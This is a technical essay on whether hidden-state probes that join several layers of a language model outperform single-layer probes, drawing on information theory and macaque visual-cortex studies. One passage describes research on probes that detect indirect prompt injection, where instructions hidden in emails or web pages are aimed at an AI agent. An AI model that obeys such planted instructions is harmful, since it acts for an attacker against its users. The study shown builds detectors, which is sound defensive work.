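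The probe on three joined layers discarded nothing from them, but it scored only 0.870. Separate linear probes on the same layers, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth, scored 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934. The joint probe could have matched the middle layer's probe by setting its weights on the other two layers to zero, so its lower score must come from a failure of fitting, which Lee and colleagues don't explain. The same failure may have affected the probe on differences between successive layers, since adding up enough of those differences recovers most of each layer's state.

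The probe that treats layers as steps in time resembles the recurrent network from the macaque study more closely than CLAP does. It models the state as changing continuously with depth and uses a small neural network to classify the result. It scored 0.890, the best of the seven but still below the middle layer alone. A fair test would first show that the joint probe can match the best single layer among its inputs.

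### Reading a false answer and writing one

A hallucination detector in use has to judge text the model is writing, but these models read answers from a dataset. Lee and colleagues tested how much this difference matters in a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 TruthfulQA examples. They took the direction δ from the supplied answers and applied it to the states from the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and δ was almost at right angles to the direction for the model's own answers. They therefore limit their conclusions to supplied answers and treat detection during writing as a separate problem.

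The pilot doesn't show that probing the model's own answers requires more than one layer. It took a single direction from one setting and applied it in another, and a new single-layer probe trained on the model's own answers might do well. But the pilot means that CLAP's poor result here can't overturn the results Suresh and colleagues obtained on text the models had written.

The direction also changes between datasets. The directions for different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within TruthfulQA, two sets of questions from different categories gave directions with a cosine of about 0.85. Mistral's probes, when moved to a new dataset and adapted with 500 labelled examples from it, scored 0.703 on average, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start. A layer and a probe that work well on one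 collection of false statements may therefore work poorly on another.

### Joining layers end to end

Two studies with other aims also tested concatenation, and neither found much benefit. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that read outside material such as emails and web pages. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, which is called indirect prompt injection. The probes had to detect whether the latest tool result contained such an attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

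The researchers trained the probes in eight settings and tested them in 16 others, where the tasks, the attacks and the agent's instructions were all new. Across eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, probes on the best single layer had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979. They then compared single layers with groups of three adjacent layers at four depths. The average AUROC over the four depths fell from 0.964 with one layer to 0.956 with three. At the best depth, it was 0.972 with one layer and 0.971 with three.

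Adjacent layers are the least promising to join because their states are very similar, as Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding two neighboring layers to a single-layer probe triples the number of weights but adds little new information. The extra weights can also fit peculiarities of the eight training settings that don't hold in the test. Joining layers from different parts of the model would have been a stronger test of whether one layer is enough. Dong and colleagues also tried two kinds of neural network as probes, and both did worse than the linear probe, with one layer or three.

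Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined every layer. Their main aim was to train a probe on one model and use it on another, but they also compared ordinary probes within the same model. In one task, six models faced multiple-choice questions, and a probe had to predict the correct option from the state just before the model answered. The single-layer probe read a layer at 80% of the model's depth. The researchers fitted the all-layer probe with penalties of different strengths:

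| Questions | One layer | All layers, weak penalty | All layers, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, four options | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| SciQ, four options | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

With the weak penalty, the joint probe matched or trailed the single layer on five of the six sets. With the strong penalty, it was ahead on all six, by 0.001 to 0.008. A researcher who tried only one penalty could have reported either result. Bakker and Louizos don't give single-layer scores under the strong penalty, and Lee and colleagues' experience suggests that those scores might have improved too.

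They also found little difference between using all layers and using one when probes had to predict whether a separate safety model would label a response as unsafe. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful subjects, probes scored 0.961 with all layers and 0.965 with one. On Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations, they scored 0.892 with all layers and 0.886 with one.

A nonlinear probe could find relations between layers that a weighted sum can't express. Bakker and Louizos tried one with 64 hidden units on the same safety tasks. Reading all the layers lowered its score from 0.925 to 0.847 on BeaverTails and from 0.835 to 0.729 on Toxic-chat. They suggest that the larger input may need a different penalty, but they did not isolate the cause. Overfitting is likely, because for Llama-3.1-8B the probe on all layers had more than eight million weights to learn from 600 training examples.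 On BeaverTails, about 12 to 73 of those examples were unsafe, depending on the model. The experiment therefore had little chance of finding a relation between layers, even if one existed.

Bakker and Louizos's method for moving probes between models offers a better test, because it can use all the layers without adding weights to the probe. They run a few hundred reference examples through the model and describe each new example by the angles between its state and the reference states. Whether the states come from one layer or from all the layers joined together, the probe gets one number per reference example.

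After the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem, they used these angles to predict whether the final answer would be correct. An ordinary single-layer probe scored 0.779. The angles scored 0.816 with one layer and 0.818 with all of them. Nearly all the improvement came from using angles, and the other layers added 0.002.

Extra layers were more useful when conditions changed. A probe trained on TruthfulQA's two-option questions and tested on SciQ's scored 0.853 with angles from one layer and 0.880 with angles from all layers. The difference was larger after the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples to make it refuse harmful requests. An existing probe that used angles from six layers together lost 0.003, while probes that used only one of those layers lost 0.130 on average. That average may hide a single layer that was nearly as stable as the group. Still, these results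 are the study's strongest evidence for reading several layers, though they concern robustness more than missing information.

### The wrong layer or the wrong component

If joining layers adds so little, the simplest explanation for the improvements over last-layer probes is that the last layer is the wrong one to probe. Skean and colleagues showed in 2025 that intermediate layers of language models can outperform the last one across a wide range of tasks. In Lee and colleagues' results, the middle layer's AUROC was 0.023 higher than the last layer's, and the best layer's was another 0.011 higher.

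No single rule finds the best layer in every model. The prompt-injection signal that Dong and colleagues studied was strongest at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2 and layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. Performance also depended on which token the probe read. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.980 at a token near the start of the agent's turn, but only 0.794 just after the agent had written its next action. A poor choice of token reduced performance by far more than adding layers improved it in any of these studies.

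A layer also has several parts, and most probes read only the residual stream that leaves it. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared eight places within each layer, including the output of attention and several points inside the MLP. They trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models and measured each one's gain over a probe on the last layer's residual stream.

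In the vision models, the best place to read was the MLP's hidden activations (the values midway through its calculation) in 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the residual stream in only 5.9%. Choosing the best layer and component raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points in one mid-sized model and by 1.7 to 2.4 points in three others. On average, the best layer of the residual stream captured 31.9% of the possible gain, and the best layer of the hidden activations captured 78.1%. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best places using the test results.

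Depth may matter more for language models. Odonnat and colleagues' best simple rule for these models was to always read the output of the normalisation step just before the MLP at 60% of the model's depth, which obtained 86% of the possible gain. That step rescales the residual stream to a standard size after attention has added to it. The rescaling may help because they averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a text, and without it a few tokens with very long vectors could dominate the average.

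Other language-model results do favor probing the components. An April 2026 study of harmful intent found that probes on attention and MLP activations outperformed probes on the residual stream. In one of the models that Suresh and colleagues tested, a probe on a single attention head beat CLAP.

A probe can score better on a component than on the residual stream even when the stream contains the same information. An MLP receives only the residual stream at the same token, so it can make information easier to read but can't add any. It combines the numbers in the stream nonlinearly and usually spreads them over a longer vector, much as the hidden units of a nonlinear probe would. Attention, however, can add information from earlier tokens.

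The distinction between a snapshot and a joint decoder is also less clear when a probe reads a component. What an MLP adds to the residual stream equals the state after it minus the state before it. A linear probe on the MLP's output therefore gives the same score as a linear probe on the two states concatenated, with equal and opposite weights on the two states. The same probe can be described as reading one component at one layer or as reading how the state changes. For this kind of change, the second state is convenient but not necessary, because the MLP computes its output from the first state alone, and a flexible enough probe could do the same.

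## What a single layer can lack in principle

Like an MLP, a whole layer computes its output entirely from its input, which limits what information several layers can contain that a single layer lacks. How strict this limit is depends on whether a probe reads every token or just one, and on what counts as information.

### Reading every token

Let Hₗ stand for all the residual-stream vectors at layer l, one for each token of the text. The next layer has no other input and adds no randomness, so

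Hₗ₊₁ = Fₗ(Hₗ)

where the function Fₗ is the same for every text. Mutual information, written I(Y; X), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about a label Y. By the data processing inequality, no function of X can contain more information about Y than X itself does. Applied to each layer in turn, this gives

I(Y; H₀) ≥ I(Y; H₁) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; H_L)

Joining layers doesn't get around the limit. Anyone who has Hₗ can run the rest of the model and obtain every later layer, so

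I(Y; Hₗ, Hₗ₊₁, …, H_L) = I(Y; Hₗ)

For a decoder that reads every token, later layers therefore add no information to an earlier one, and the input contains at least as much information as any later layer.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used the inequality to question what probing is for. They proved that the states of BERT, an early language model, can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Researchers who want to measure mutual information should always use the most powerful probe they can train, and the result will describe only the text. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

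### Reading one token

Most probes read a single token's vector, and the argument does not hold for a single token. Attention brings in content from other tokens, so a token's state at layer 10 depends on other tokens' states at layer 9 as well as its own. For example, the input vector for the word "it" contains little more than the word itself, but a few layers later the vector may also contain information about what "it" refers to.

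Content can disappear as well. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP can read a stored vector from the residual stream and add its negative, which leaves zeros in its place. Another component working in parallel can then store something new there. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a way to look for such erasure in a trained model. If b is what a component wrote and a is the state at some later layer, the ratio

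a · b / ‖b‖²

is 1 when all of b is still there and 0 when it has gone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports convincing evidence from a small model, in which several attention heads removed what a head in the first layer had written.

Suppose attention writes one fact into a token's residual stream at layer 3, an MLP erases it at layer 8, and attention writes another fact in the same place at layer 10. A probe at layer 5 can read the first fact and a probe at layer 12 can read the second, but no single layer contains both.

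In a trained model, though, erasure is almost never complete. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same state at the last token. The distance between the two states is a type of smooth function of the weights that must be zero either everywhere or only on a set with zero volume. One can construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and training by gradient descent can't move them into it.

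Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted states less than a millionth apart as collisions and found none at any layer they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding the weights to as few as four bits produced no collisions either.

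If one token's state identifies the whole prompt, it contains everything the prompt reveals about any label. A single layer would then lack no information in Shannon's sense, even when the probe reads only one token, and the erased fact in the example would leave some trace.

A probe can rarely make use of such a trace, because a weighted sum and a threshold can't carry out the search needed to decode it. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, by trying candidates for each token until the computed state matched the observed one. But they needed a copy of the model and the states of all the tokens at one layer, and they left efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also notes that the problem has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing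 it.

### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to the predictors that an observer is able to use. Call this family of predictors V. It might contain every linear probe. Let f[x](y) be the probability that a predictor f assigns to the correct label y after receiving x. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

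H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Usable information is the improvement over the best guess without any input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If the family is linear probes, this quantity is how much lower the cross-entropy loss is for the best possible probe than for a constant guess. If the family includes every function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. For linear regression, it is proportional to R², the share of variance the predictor explains.

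Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the original text, since it could be decrypted with unlimited computation. But the encrypted version is almost useless to a predictor that can only process ordinary language. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas no processing can increase Shannon information, by the data processing inequality. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a state that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information but low usable information.

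The dispute over layers then becomes a question about two quantities. With V as the linear probes, is

I_V(h₀, h₁, …, h_L → Y)

larger than the highest I_V(hₗ → Y) of any one layer? It can't be smaller, because a joint probe can set its weights on the other layers to zero. These are the values for the best possible probes, however, and a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of examples. The bound that Xu and colleagues derive for the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family. A joint probe belongs to a larger family than a single-layer one, so it can do worse in practice even when it could do better in principle. Conditional probing, which measures what one input adds to another, builds on the same definition.

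### A separate weight vector for each update

For linear probes, the residual stream's simple structure shows exactly what a joint probe gains. Let uₖ be the update that layer k adds. A token's state after layer m is its original vector plus all the updates so far:

hₘ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ

A joint linear probe has a weight vector wₘ for each layer and adds up the products:

score = Σₘ wₘ · hₘ

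Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting the terms that belong to each update gives

score = v₀ · h₀ + Σₖ vₖ · uₖ, where vₖ = wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + … + w_L

An update is present in every later state, so a joint probe applies the weights of all those layers to it. Setting wₖ = vₖ − vₖ₊₁ (and w_L = v_L for the last layer) produces any chosen vectors v, so the probe can give each update any weight vector.

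A linear probe on layer m alone must apply the same vector, w, to the original token embedding and to every update up to layer m, and it gives no weight to what later layers add. These restrictions are the only difference between it and a joint linear probe.

Averaging the scores of separate probes also gives different updates different vectors, but training never adjusts those vectors to work in combination.

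A joint probe has an advantage over a single-layer probe only where the layers' updates to the stream overlap. If the updates occupy independent subspaces, a single vector can match v₁ in the first layer's subspace, v₂ in the second's, and so on. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes distinct subspaces that encode different types of information. Llama 3.1 8B has room for some separation between layers, since its 32 layers would each have 128 dimensions if they divided the stream's 4,096 equally.

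### A signal hidden under a larger one

A small example shows how large that advantage can be. Reduce each layer's state to one number. Layer 1 contains a nuisance n, some irrelevant feature of the text that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often and independently of n. Layer 2 adds it to the stream:

h₁ = n

h₂ = n + y

A probe on layer 1 does no better than chance. The best probe on layer 2 predicts +1 when the number is positive. If n is normally distributed, this prediction is correct with probability Φ(1/10), or about 54%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Layer 2 contains only about 0.007 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1.

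Averaging the two scores doesn't help. The layer 1 probe, trained by itself, learns a weight of zero, because n is unrelated to the label. The average is then just half the layer 2 score, which is still right 54% of the time. A joint probe can give layer 1 a weight of −1 and layer 2 a weight of +1:

h₂ − h₁ = y

It is always right, and it owes this to a layer that contains no information about the label.

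Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that layer 2 alone identifies the prompt. The example is consistent with this if n can take only certain values. Suppose n is always a multiple of 4. Dividing h₂ by 4 then leaves a remainder of 1 when y is +1 and 3 when y is −1. A decoder that calculates remainders can therefore recover y from layer 2 alone without error, although a linear probe can use almost none of this information.

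Layers can complement each other in other ways. Let a and b be independent facts about the text, each 0 or 1 equally often, and suppose the model erases a before it writes b. The last two rows below use these facts with two different labels. All the probes are linear and trained with the cross-entropy loss:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Label | Best single layer | Averaged scores | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
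| n | n + y | y | 54% | 54% | 100% |
| a | b | Whether both facts are 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| a | b | Whether the facts differ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the label requires both facts, each probe outputs 0 if its own fact is 0 and one half if it is 1. The average reaches one half only when both facts are 1, so a suitable threshold separates the classes perfectly. Decoding this label requires several layers, but no single decoder needs them all as input. When the label depends on whether the facts differ, even a joint linear probe fails, and only a nonlinear joint decoder succeeds. Anthes and colleagues' recurrent network could have found such a relation in the macaque recordings, but most of the joint probes researchers have tried on language models could not have found one.

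### What a real network would have to do

A real layer has thousands of numbers, so a single-layer probe can avoid the problem in the first case in the table in several ways. If n also appears somewhere else in the state at layer 2, the probe can subtract it without using layer 1. If the model writes y along many directions, each with its own independent nuisance of the same size, a probe on layer 2 is right 84% of the time with 100 directions and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

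For the example to occur in a real network, a layer would have to write the label along only a few directions, where the stream already varies a great deal from text to text, and the rest of the same state would have to reveal nothing about that variation. The layer would also have to add little noise of its own. If layer 2 added fresh noise as large as n along with the label, subtracting layer 1 would leave that noise in place and the joint probe would be back at 54%. Finally, no later layer could write the label again more clearly, because a probe of that layer could then read it.

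These conditions are demanding but not implausible. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes outlier dimensions in the residual stream, which could act as a large nuisance, but only if their values differed between texts, because a probe's constant term cancels any fixed offset.

The example is possible even when layers are highly similar. In it, layer 1 accounts for 99% of the variance of layer 2, and the remaining 1% is the entire signal. The same caution applies to Oskin's finding, cited in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), that the residual stream rotates from layer to layer almost like a rigid body. If layer 2 were exactly the same rotation of layer 1 for every text, a linear probe on either layer could reproduce any linear probe on both. A joint linear probe can gain only from the part of the later state that is not a linear function of the earlier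 one. Knowing that the rotation is almost rigid doesn't tell us how much that part reveals about a given label.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between a token's states at successive layers in Pythia-410m, a small open model. The first and last layers turned the state by close to 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, most of the layers between turned it by similar small angles, around 26 degrees. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper versions of the model, each middle layer made a smaller change. The changes made by successive layers were nearly uncorrelated in direction.

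Liu and colleagues infer that most middle layers work as an ensemble, in which each layer makes a rough estimate of the same overall change and the stream averages out their errors. If so, a joint probe may have little advantage over a single-layer probe. Suppose every layer writes the same amount of signal along the same direction, plus an independent error of the same size. The best decoder then weights all the updates equally, as a single-layer probe on the last of these layers already does. A joint probe would do better only if some layers were noisier than others, because it could give those layers less weight.

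The inference rests on indirect evidence, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same statistics. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues' work doesn't explain why the layers would behave alike. Their data are also compatible with different groups of layers doing different jobs. When they traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", one group of layers retrieved associations with the Space Needle and a later group extracted the city. Layers could be averaging within each group while the two groups hold different information. That would be another reason to join distant layers instead of neighbouring ones.

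Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer similar evidence from a study of reasoning, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They trained probes on the updates of single layers to recognise the pattern in short sequences such as "cat dog dog cat", then tested each probe on sequences with the same patterns but entirely different words. Probes on the updates of middle layers transferred best, and the identity of the words had become harder to decode there. The updates of middle layers also tended to point in new directions or against existing ones, while those of outer layers reinforced existing directions. Probes on updates are a restricted type of joint probe, but the comparison between layers doesn't show that a probe on one full state would have missed the pattern.

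### Depth is a poor match for time

The data processing argument doesn't apply to brain recordings. Electrodes sample a few hundred sites, and activity at those sites at 120 milliseconds isn't a function of activity at the same sites at 74 milliseconds. It also depends on unrecorded neurons, random variation and new input from V4. A later time bin can therefore add Shannon information. In this respect, a patch of IT resembles a single token, which receives new content from other tokens at every layer.

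They differ in how they retain old content. A simple model of a neural population lets its activity fade by a factor λ in each time bin and adds new input uₖ:

xₘ = uₘ + λuₘ₋₁ + λ²uₘ₋₂ + …

In a model where a fraction λ of activity carries over from each time bin to the next, input from five bins earlier remains at 1/32 of its original strength if λ is one half. The residual stream has the same form, with layers in place of time bins and λ = 1, so early updates don't fade.

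Fading makes a signal hardest to recover when the recording is noisy. A decoder given exact values could multiply a faded signal by 32 and recover it, but doing the same to a noisy recording also multiplies the noise. A decoder that also has the earlier bin can read the signal at full strength. A language model's forward pass has no recording noise, so only the other content of the stream can hide an early update. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* cites evidence that the length of the stream's vectors grows exponentially with depth, so early updates make up a shrinking share of the total.

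Recurrence is another difference between visual cortex and language models. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights across layers, as a recurrent network does across steps, by training small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When all the layers of the large network had the same weights, its states followed a smooth path, and the imitation error eventually fell roughly as the inverse cube of the small network's depth. When each layer had its own weights, the path resembled a random walk, and the error fell only as the inverse of depth, which is an exponent of 1. Real language models fit the second pattern, with an estimated exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. A token's path through the layers therefore seems to lack the smooth dynamics that the word "trajectory" suggests.

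### Signs of depth in the timing of IT

Several studies nevertheless find that the response in IT passes through something like a series of layers over time. In *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy*, Xiao, Vinken and Livingstone (2025) looked for the images that excited IT neurons most in different time bins, and found that these images changed during the response. The images preferred early were simpler or had fewer parts, and neurons responded to them quickly and briefly. Responses to the images preferred later were slower and lasted longer. The neurons' preferences matched the early layers of an image network sooner and more briefly than they matched the deep layers. The researchers propose that the response in IT repeats, over time, the stages that the signal passed through on its way there.

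Other work supports this progression. *Dynamic shape synthesis in posterior inferotemporal cortex* reports that neurons in this area first signalled single fragments of an outline, and that information about combinations of fragments then built up over about 60 milliseconds. Anthes and colleagues found a similar shift from early to late layers of ResNet18, and Kar (2019) found that deeper networks predicted late responses better.

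In *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by adding recurrent connections to a shallow image network and searching for arrangements that improved recognition. One resulting network had about 75% as many parameters as ResNet-34 and recognized images nearly as well, although ResNet-34 has almost twice as many layers. The recurrent networks also predicted the late part of V4 and IT responses better than the shallow network without recurrence. Letting each unit's activity fade over time did not improve recognition on its own, so the benefit came from the connections between units.

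Nayebi and colleagues mapped model units to neurons with the same weights at every time point, reasoning that a unit can't stand for one neuron at 100 milliseconds and another at 110. Studies that match a different layer to each time bin don't meet this standard. The residual stream partly meets it, because the same 4,096 coordinates continue from layer to layer, much as the same electrodes record in every time bin.

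Some evidence for matching layers to time comes from whole-brain recordings. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared each layer of an image network with magnetic signals from people's brains, millisecond by millisecond, and reported that earlier layers matched earlier signals. Signals passing from one brain area to the next could explain that order, as with the magnetic recordings of Rajaei and colleagues, so recordings from within IT are better evidence.

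Deep networks also match brain activity less well later in the response. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* compared deep networks with models based on labelled visual and semantic features of the images. The networks explained activity in early visual areas better between 66 and 128 milliseconds, but the feature models did better in higher areas from 146 milliseconds.

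A rival account explains the timing by feedback rather than extra depth. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, recorded from three stages of face processing in macaques. About 30 milliseconds after their first response, neurons at the intermediate stage lost their preference for faces and on average came to prefer other images, while neurons at the higher stage still preferred faces. This would be expected if higher areas send predictions back and intermediate neurons then signal only the errors. On this account, a late response represents a difference from earlier activity, and a decoder would need that earlier activity, or the activity of the higher area, to interpret it.

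Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* describes a further departure from a fixed hierarchy. In it, the neuroscientist Tsao, whose team studied face cells in IT, reports that the cells' code changes completely within a very short time. Such a change would favour a joint decoder, and it is the opposite of a running sum.

These comparisons all use image networks, so they support the claim that processing over time in IT serves some of the same functions as depth in a vision model, but they don't show that depth in a language model has the properties that made a joint decoder useful in IT. Fading, noise and shared weights are all reasons to think it doesn't.

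### Token position as an alternative

The sequence of tokens has several of the properties that the sequence of layers lacks. A language model applies the same weights at every position, as a recurrent network does at every step. When it generates text, each word it produces becomes its next input, and the choice of word is usually partly random, so new information keeps arriving. This mechanism is closer to cortex than processing across layers is, but the new information makes the experiment less like the one in macaques, where the photograph stayed the same throughout.

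In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's readings across tokens contain information that a single reading misses. They studied seven models that write out their reasoning before answering. At each token, a probe estimated how likely the final response was to be harmful, which gave a series of probabilities for each text. They then summarised each series with features such as its average, trend and volatility, and trained a second classifier on those features.

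They compared this classifier with one static probe score for the whole text in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 cases where the static probe had an AUROC below 0.70, using the path raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. Where the static probe was already strong, the gain was small or absent.

Some of the large gains may come from correcting the probe's errors rather than from information in the path. On one dataset, the static probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.307, well below chance. Reversing its output would have given 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.802 when trained on different data and 0.933 when trained on data from the same source as the test, so reversal explains a large part of the improvement but not all.

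A probe that read only the last token averaged 0.720, while one that took each internal feature's largest value across all tokens averaged 0.925. Most of the benefit of using all the tokens therefore came from pooling, which ignores their order. The path itself added little on familiar data. In the macaque recordings, by contrast, averaging over time barely helped.

The path of hidden states over tokens can also repeat information that is visible in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict, from the hidden states of successive reasoning steps, whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both sizes of Qwen3 model they tested. A classifier that used only features of the written text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored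 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers also trained a probe to find the step after which the smaller model could no longer reach the right answer. In ten runs, it never did better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the text.

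## How to tell joint information from better choice and averaging

A probe on several layers can beat a probe on one for four reasons. It may have access to a better layer. It may average out mistakes that a single probe makes. It may have more weights, which let it fit more complicated patterns. Or it may detect something that only a combination of layers reveals, as in the example where subtracting layer 1 from layer 2 exposes the label. Only this last case requires a joint decoder, and a higher score alone doesn't distinguish it from the others.

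### A control for each cause

To check that a joint probe doesn't do better just because it reads a better layer, a researcher has to compare it with the best of the layers it reads, and choose that layer without looking at the test data. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*. They trained linear probes at every layer of six models to predict whether a document was relevant to a search query, and used validation data to choose the layer. They also kept all documents for a query in the same data split, so that a probe couldn't benefit from having seen the query in training.

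Using the test data to choose the layer makes the single-layer score too high. Suppose all 32 layers of a model are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will then be about 0.02 too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because researchers score all the layers on the same texts, which makes the errors similar. When Lee and colleagues separated selection from testing more strictly, they found an inflation of at most 0.010. They call this negligible, but 0.010 is five times the gain of their method, LayerMix, over the best single layer.

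Averaging helps because a probe learns its weights from a limited number of texts, so the weights contain some sampling error. Probes on different layers make partly different errors, and averaging their scores cancels some of them. The average may also do better because the layers hold separate evidence. To test this, a researcher could train five probes on the same layer, each on a different random resample of the training texts, and average their scores. If this average performs as well as one over five layers, separate evidence isn't needed to explain the gain. Resampling can't cancel errors that come from the training set as a whole, so the comparison is worth repeating with more data. Sampling error shrinks as the training set grows, but a gain from separate evidence should remain.

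Extra weights often hurt a linear probe, but they can help a nonlinear probe, or any probe that trains for a fixed number of steps. One control is to keep the joint probe the same size but replace the states of its additional layers with states from other, randomly chosen texts. If the joint probe still beats the single-layer probe, its advantage can't come from information about the text in those additional layers.

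A slightly different shuffle tests whether the probe uses combinations of layers. The researcher swaps the additional layers' states only between training texts with the same label, then tests the probe on intact data. Each layer keeps its own evidence about the label, but the combined states no longer come from the same text. In the two-layer example, layer 1's state would now come from a text with a different nuisance value, so subtracting it would no longer help, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 54%. In a real model, some of the loss could instead arise because the shuffle makes similar layers look independent, so the probe gives too much weight to evidence they share. Comparing the joint probe with averaged scores too would guard against mistaking this loss for a sign of joint information.

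### Control tasks

Researchers have a standard way to check whether a probe succeeds through its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn in the same proportions as the real ones, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. They then calculated

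selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore reflect its greater capacity. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy almost unchanged, at 97.2%, and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which many researchers used to limit their probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

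Researchers could run the same test on a joint probe. If reading all the layers raised accuracy by one point on the real task and by ten on the control, memorisation could plausibly explain the gain.

However, the control score also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word. In ELMo, probes on the first recurrent layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer could rely more on the word's identity, because that layer is closer to the input. A joint probe that includes the earliest layers would have the same advantage on the control task, even with no more weights than a single-layer probe.

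*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar difficulty. Its probe reached 74.48% on a control task that assigned each word a random part of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another check had indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels are unrelated to what the network encodes, as control tasks assume. When a label depends on the word, a probe can partly recover the label from any state that identifies the word. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as evidence that the network encodes a property, but low selectivity is more ambiguous.

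Recent studies have adapted the idea to labels that belong to whole states or texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

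*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Its control keeps each sequence of labels whole but assigns it to a different input. Control probes with the same capacity and training budget as the real probes scored only as well as position alone allows, while the real probes were nearly perfect on two of the three tasks.

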